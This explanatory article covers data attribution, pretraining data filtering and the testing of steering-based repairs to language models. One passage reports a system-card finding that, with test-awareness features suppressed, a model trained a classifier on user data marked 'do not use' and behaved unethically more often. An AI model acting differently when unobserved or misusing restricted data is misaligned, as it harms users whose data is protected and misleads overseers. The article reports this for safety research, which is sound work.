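Rosser and Lee's results are narrower than their title suggests. A reader objected that the title was mildly misleading, and the researchers replied that they associated data filtering with post-training and that the work was not relevant to pretraining. Their small assistant also gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official one. The results show that filtering fine-tuning data often fails to change an assistant's general habits, several of which the model may have learned before fine-tuning.

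### Attributing behaviour to a concept

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organization FAR.AI, reports much better results from filtering. It starts from a weakness of ordinary influence scores. If a developer measures a behaviour by the model's loss on one answer, the highest scores may go to training examples that share that answer's wording. For a violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking scored highly.

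Concept Influence keeps the formula for the influence score but changes the measure of behaviour to v · a, where a is the model's activations at one layer and v is a direction that represents a concept, such as an "evil" persona. On the same answer, it pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Two simpler scores avoid the expensive calculation:

vector filter = v · a(training answer)

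projection difference = v · [ a(training answer) − a(model's own answer) ]

Suppose the training answer scores 3 along the direction and the answer the model would already give scores 2.8. The vector filter gives this example a high score of 3, but the projection difference is only 0.2, because the example would teach the model little that it doesn't already do. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence scores.

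Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, deleted the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and retrained. Deleting the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced evil or sycophantic behaviour, and training only on them increased it. On insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset, and about ten times as high after training on a small subset of high-ranked examples.

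Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence scores did. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, where the mistakes bore little surface resemblance to evil answers. Projection difference was the best method for reducing sycophancy on two of the datasets, so no method was best in every case.

These results do not contradict those of Rosser and Lee, whose methods also worked when half of the data came from a harmful source. Kowal and colleagues also tested ordinary data, which is the more relevant comparison. They trained Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2 to 3% are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and the score on MTBench, a test of instruction following, from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the vector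 filter ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same MTBench score of 67.

Keeping only the 5% of the data judged safest removed about five sixths of the increase in the evil score, but that increase was less than two points on a scale of 100. It also meant discarding 95% of the data, compared with 10% or 25% in the OLMo experiments. The evil score generally rose with the amount of data, so part of the benefit may have come from training on less. The result is still useful to a developer who has more data than the model needs. Deleting a small suspicious set leaves many other examples that could cause the same behaviour, and keeping only a small safe set leaves far fewer.

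Kowal and colleagues also deleted data by concept, removing every example in which the most influential SAE features were active. Concept Influence again gave better results than ordinary influence scores. The researchers suggest that filtering groups of related data may be more robust than filtering individual examples, which would make sense if the other examples in a group can substitute for any one that is removed.

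Filtering can also work on a harmful behaviour that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* describes one that emerged in OLMo 2 during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The researchers either deleted the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs or swapped their accepted and rejected answers, then repeated the training. Ranking the pairs with a probe reduced the behaviour more than ranking them with gradients or a language model.

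### Removing a whole subject before pretraining

Developers can avoid much of the problem of earlier sources by filtering the data before training starts. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, aiming to keep out knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. They listed about 6,000 terms specific to the subject and flagged every document with two or more of them, about 10% of the data. For most of the training they discarded every flagged document, and for the last 50 billion tokens they discarded only the flagged documents that a classifier confirmed.

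The filtered model scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological risk, with no notable loss of general knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 300 million tokens of papers from the field the questions cover, which raised its score, but the score stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered model's score, although it broke a safeguard that the researchers had added to another model after training.

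Discarding so much text made it unlikely that another document would supply the missing facts. A member of the team later wrote that they had replaced the discarded text with extra general biology texts, which preserved most of the harmless knowledge. At this scale, the model apparently could not work out the specialized facts from the general ones. EleutherAI also notes that filtering seems to work for biological risk but not for toxicity. That fits the OLMo results, since a model can pick up a tone or habit from almost any text, but relatively few texts contain a given specialized fact.

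Anthropic had less success with a narrower target. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model kept

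(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 67%

of its advantage over guessing. General knowledge, code and prose did not noticeably suffer.

Choosing data more carefully did not necessarily help. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best of the classifiers on test documents but was too expensive to run on everything, so the team also tried it as a second check after a smaller classifier. Models trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest this was because real web pages differed from the artificial documents they had used to test the classifiers.

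An Anthropic employee later wrote that removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on the company's models, and that broader filtering had mixed results. A larger effect would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful for science. The employee gave no figures, and the company's models and tests differ from EleutherAI's, so the amount of text removed may not explain the whole difference in results. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also raises the possibility that some dangerous capabilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

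Broad filtering can still leave fragments of a subject in documents about something else. *DETER* (2026) describes a filter for medical knowledge that discards about 20% of the training text but leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps. Filtering individual tokens removes those passages too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that even a poor classifier can be highly effective if developers lower its threshold, which catches more of the unwanted material but also removes more harmless text.

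A model can also get the filtered information from its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions based on abstracts of papers about biological risk. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. A search tool that found the right paper could therefore restore much of what the filter had removed.

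## What evidence justifies acting on an attribution

Some repairs fail even when the attribution behind them is accurate, so accuracy alone does not justify acting. A developer also needs evidence about the planned change. Joshi and colleagues use a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort such evidence into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence at one level cannot establish a claim at a higher one.

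### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Evidence of association comes from observing a model without changing it. Suppose a probe uses the activations at layer 12 to predict whether a text is positive or negative, and classifies 92% of new texts correctly. This is evidence that sentiment can be read from layer 12, but not that the model uses this information or that altering it would change the output. Observational scores for SAE features are also evidence of association, so they do not establish how steering those features will affect the output.

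Interventional evidence comes from changing part of a model and measuring the result. If overwriting one attention head's activations changes which name the model writes, a researcher can claim that overwriting them has this effect on average, for prompts like the ones tested. The result does not show that only this head could produce the effect, or that the effect will occur on other kinds of prompt.

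Counterfactual claims are about what would have happened in one particular case. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask whether it would have written "Rome" if layer 5 had held the activations that "The Colosseum is in" produces. Joshi and colleagues would answer this with the three steps that Karimi and colleagues used for loan applicants: infer the background conditions of the original run, replace the activations, and recompute the output.

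Joshi and colleagues argue that overwriting activations covers only the second step. That seems too strict for a network without randomness, because rerunning the same prompt reproduces every condition. Their warning matters more for claims about concepts. Whether the answer would have changed if the model had represented a different location depends on what else we choose to hold fixed.

A repair mostly needs interventional evidence, because it is meant to change many future answers. An investigator who wants to know what caused one harmful answer needs counterfactual evidence.

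*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites a result by Sudheendra and Srivastava, who found that a probe could tell almost perfectly from a model's activations whether an argument was logically valid, even where the model's own answers were close to chance. But altering the activations along the probe's direction had only weak effects, which were not specific when compared with those of random directions. The evidence supports the claim that validity can be read from the activations, but not the stronger claim that the model relies on this information when it judges arguments. A developer who steered along that direction to improve the model's reasoning would probably have achieved little.

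A successful intervention also shows only that a feature can affect behaviour, not how much of the behaviour's normal variation it explains. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives an example. Anthropic suppressed features linked to recognizing that a situation is a test. With one of them suppressed, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use", which it normally refused to do, and unethical behaviour became more common overall. Anthropic then took 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model to 100 prompts that tempted it to misbehave. The features' natural activity only weakly predicted which answers were misaligned, though it may have varied too little to predict much because all 100 prompts were tests.

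Even deciding which level a claim belongs to can be hard. Seven language models were given the same instructions to classify the 186 claims that Joshi and colleagues collected, and the share labeled as going beyond the evidence ranged from 34% to 66% across models.

### Judging attributions by the decisions they support

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a more practical standard. They call a piece of interpretability research actionable if it leads people to decisions that they would not otherwise have taken and that serve some goal outside interpretability, such as a safer model. They judge this by two criteria:

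- **Concreteness** is how precisely the research specifies the action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low, and full instructions for making a change score high.
- **Validation** is how well tests support the action. An untried plan to edit a certain layer may be very concrete but has no validation.

Robot learning provides one example of a useful decision based on attribution. Agia and colleagues used influence functions to find demonstrations that harmed a robot's performance, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

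Orgad and colleagues also count model editing methods such as ROME as both concrete and validated. ROME's edits passed their tests, but Hase and colleagues found that they worked about as well in layers where tracing a fact had shown little effect. The two criteria therefore need a further comparison, because testing an action validates the attribution that suggested it only if someone also tries the action without using the attribution. Orgad and colleagues ask for this comparison in their more detailed criteria, which require a component to explain the behaviour better than the alternatives.

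One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which basic research will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't want to exclude exploratory work. They point out that an early account of feed-forward modules as memories included no particular recommendation for action but later led to model editing.

Joshi and colleagues worry instead that a repair can succeed on a test for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. They think success on a test may be enough for exploration, but where safety depends on the repair, developers need to know why it works and when it will stop working. A developer can use the standard of Orgad and colleagues to decide whether a repair is worth having, and that of Joshi and colleagues to decide how widely to trust it.

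### Using an attribution as a shortlist

An unreliable attribution can still help a developer decide what to test first. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100,000 SAE features would be good for steering, and the developer has time to test only 300. A random 300 would contain 0.06 good features on average. If a score puts 10 of the 20 in its top 300, 97% of that shortlist is useless for steering, but the developer finds ten good features where random selection would almost certainly have found none.

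*Look Before You Steer* (2026) used such a procedure to find features related to refusal. From each SAE, which had between 16,384 and 131,072 features, the researchers kept the 300 whose activity differed most between contrasting prompts. Testing only these 300 cuts the number of tests by a factor of more than 400 for the largest SAE. The researchers then discarded features that had too little effect on the output, which left between 75 and 300, depending on the model and SAE. All 300 passed in Llama-3.1-8B, although the threshold was low.

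Guo and colleagues found that gradient-based attribution usually had the right sign even when its estimate of size was poor, which makes it especially suitable for shortlisting.

The main drawback of a shortlist is that it can omit relevant components, such as backup attention heads when the ranking is based on the intact model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. Features whose directions resembled a probe's often steered about as well. A developer can reduce the risk by drawing candidates from more than one method. If every candidate fails, the developer has learned little about features not on the list.

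### Six checks before relying on a repair

Once a developer has a candidate, the remaining question is whether the planned change works. The checks below start with decisions that the later ones depend on:

1. Name the behaviour to change and the exact intervention.
2. Test the intervention at the strength planned for real use.
3. Make the same change to matched random targets.
4. Fix every choice, then test on fresh prompts.
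5. Measure what else changes.
6. Compare the result with a repair that needs no attribution.

"Reduce sycophancy by steering" is too vague for the first check. A testable version would be to subtract a specified direction at layer 13 while the model writes its answer, so that it agrees with fewer of users' false statements. Without this detail, a developer can keep changing the measure or the method after seeing results until something appears to work.

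The second check matters because predictions can be accurate for ordinary inputs but wrong for the change they are used to choose. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which a straight-line model accurately predicts the outcomes of past treatments, including on held-out data. But the treatment with the highest predicted benefit is the largest possible one, and its real benefit is zero. Testing on held-out data misses this error if the data covers only the old conditions, so a developer has to run the AI model with the actual intervention.

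The third check separates the effect of the chosen target from the effect of disturbing the model at all. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports steering an OLMo model towards or away from social events in stories. At one strength, steering in a random direction lowered the frequency of social events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with the unsteered model, steering towards social events appeared to raise their frequency by 17.1 points, and steering away appeared to lower it by 24.4. Compared with the random direction, the rise was 23.7 points and the fall was 17.8, so the disturbance had made steering look better at reducing social events than at increasing them. The experiment used only one random direction at each strength, and others might have had different effects.

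A random direction can also be too weak a control. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with several kinds of control, adjusting the strengths so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. The real direction moved the behaviour score by 4.23, while 95% of 320 random directions moved it by less than 2.35. For a stricter control, they rebuilt the direction from the same pairs of examples after randomly swapping the two sides of some pairs. Of 320 such controls, 95% moved the score by less than 4.12, and 4 moved it more than the real direction did.

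Even the stricter control is imperfect, because any imbalance in the swaps leaves a faint copy of the original direction, which adjusting the strength then amplifies. All four winners pointed in much the same direction as the original, so it is useful to report how closely the controls resemble the target. The controls also need as much optimization effort as the target, since random attention heads matched selected ones once Wang and Veitch optimized the edits to both. For training data, the equivalent control is to make the same change to random examples, as in the experiments on rewriting responses.

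### Why the best of 100 candidates needs a fresh test

Suppose a developer tests 100 features, none of which has any effect, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 100 random draws from a bell-shaped distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best feature will therefore appear to improve the model by

2.5 × 2 = 5 points.

A gain of 5 points would be very unlikely for one useless feature chosen in advance, but it is typical for the best of 100 useless features. That feature's expected gain on new prompts is 0. The false gain grows with the number of candidates, from about 3.1 points for the best of 10 to about 6.5 for the best of 1,000.

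Real candidates usually differ somewhat. If their true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of s and the measurement error is e, the expected share of the winner's apparent gain that is real is

s² / (s² + e²).

With s = 1 and e = 2, the best of 100 candidates appears to give about 5.6 points but really gives about 1.1. If s is 4 and e is still 2, it appears to give 11.2 and really gives 9.0. Selection error is therefore most serious when candidates are similar and the test is small.

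*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. The analysis tested so many places in the brain that some passed by chance. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, whose activations appeared to correlate with the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes errors that come from testing many places at once, and repeating the analysis on a randomized network can reveal other errors.

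In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. When the models compared versions on the same 16 test items each time, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate questions. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed this bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. A fresh test also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, estimating its rate with a standard deviation of 2 points takes about 600 prompts.

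*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) is a good example of this check. Raj used differences in mean activations to steer four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. Raj chose the layers and strengths on one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on another. The average gain was 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second, so selection error was negligible. This fits the formula, since Raj chose between a limited number of settings whose effects differed greatly.

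Testing an attribution on new prompts of the same kind is not enough if the model will face other kinds. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports a large average steering effect (4.94 in standardized units) with the original answer labels, but an effect of 0.00 when the labels were reversed. Raj's questions offered a choice between two answers, and the results only partly carried over to free writing. Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but hallucination increased slightly whether the steering was meant to increase or reduce it.

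### Side effects and simpler repairs

Raj also set a limit on damage before choosing how strongly to steer. When the limit was a loss of 1 percentage point on each of three general benchmarks, 24 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had a usable setting, but only 9 of those 24 passed both the behaviour and benchmark tests on fresh data. When the limit was 3 points, 40 of 55 passed. Some failures at the stricter limit may reflect wide margins of error, because a setting had to be clearly within the limit to pass.

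Repairs that passed three benchmarks could still harm other abilities. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 of its questions, so the fall was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Still, developers should check for side effects with some tests they did not use to select the repair, including tests of the abilities their users need most.

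The last check is whether the attribution was worth using. Orgad and colleagues criticize researchers for comparing interpretability methods only with each other, and ask for comparisons with prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. Raj did not compare steering with either. The comparison is fairest when both repairs cause the same amount of damage, because otherwise the stronger one may look better simply for being stronger. It should also include the developer's time, since finding a feature, testing it and building software to steer with it may take longer than writing a better prompt or a few hundred training examples. A repair based on attribution may still be worthwhile if it has fewer side effects, or if retraining would be too expensive.

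### How much proof a decision needs

Not every repair deserves all six checks. Let p be the probability that a repair works, B the benefit if it does and H the harm if it does not. Without further testing, acting is better than doing nothing if

p > H / (B + H).

If acting on an attribution has a benefit of 10 when it succeeds and a harm of 1 when it fails, a 10% chance of success is enough to justify acting. If the harm is 90 instead, the developer needs to be more than 90% confident of success.

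The value of another test depends on the same quantities. Suppose a repair has an even chance of working, its benefit is 10, and a perfect test takes effort worth 2 on the same scale. If a failure would do a harm of 1, acting at once is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 on average, while testing first is worth 5 − 2 = 3, so the developer should try the repair without testing. If a failure would do a harm of 30, acting at once is worth 5 − 15 = −10, while testing first is still worth 3. Real tests are imperfect and therefore worth less, but their value still depends on these quantities.

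H is lower when an action can be undone. A researcher can switch off steering in a moment and restore an edited model from a saved copy. But a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and an applicant who earns a degree because of a lender's advice cannot get back the years spent on it. Even a reversible change does lasting harm if nobody notices that it has failed, so the developer needs to keep measuring the behaviour after the repair.

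The compute needed for a test varies just as widely. Testing a steering direction takes a few runs of the model per prompt, while testing a deletion from the training data takes several complete retrainings, plus as many for the random control. A developer who can't run these retrainings may still delete the data as a precaution, but should not count the behaviour as removed.

The harm from a failed repair also depends on what people do because they believe it worked. If a team responds by removing other safeguards or giving the model more access, the failure can leave users worse off than if the team had done nothing. A repair that replaces existing safeguards therefore needs stronger evidence than one that adds to them, for which a modest test may be enough.

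Past experience should affect the standard too. Hu and Tang show that if candidates' true effects average μ, and μ is negative, a change should be accepted only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where e is the measurement error and s is the spread of the true effects. If the average change does 2 points of harm and s and e are both 2, the threshold is 2 points. If the measurement error doubles to 4, the threshold rises to 8. In their experiments, however, none of the stricter rules they tried did better over a series of changes than accepting any apparent improvement, so the formula is a guide to single decisions.

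Sometimes a developer has to choose one of several repairs because leaving the model unchanged would be unacceptable. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomized experiments, explains that uncorrected estimates can work well in this case, since only the choice matters, not the exact size of the gain. The developer can use the best-scoring repair at once and run the fresh test afterwards to find out how much of the problem remains.
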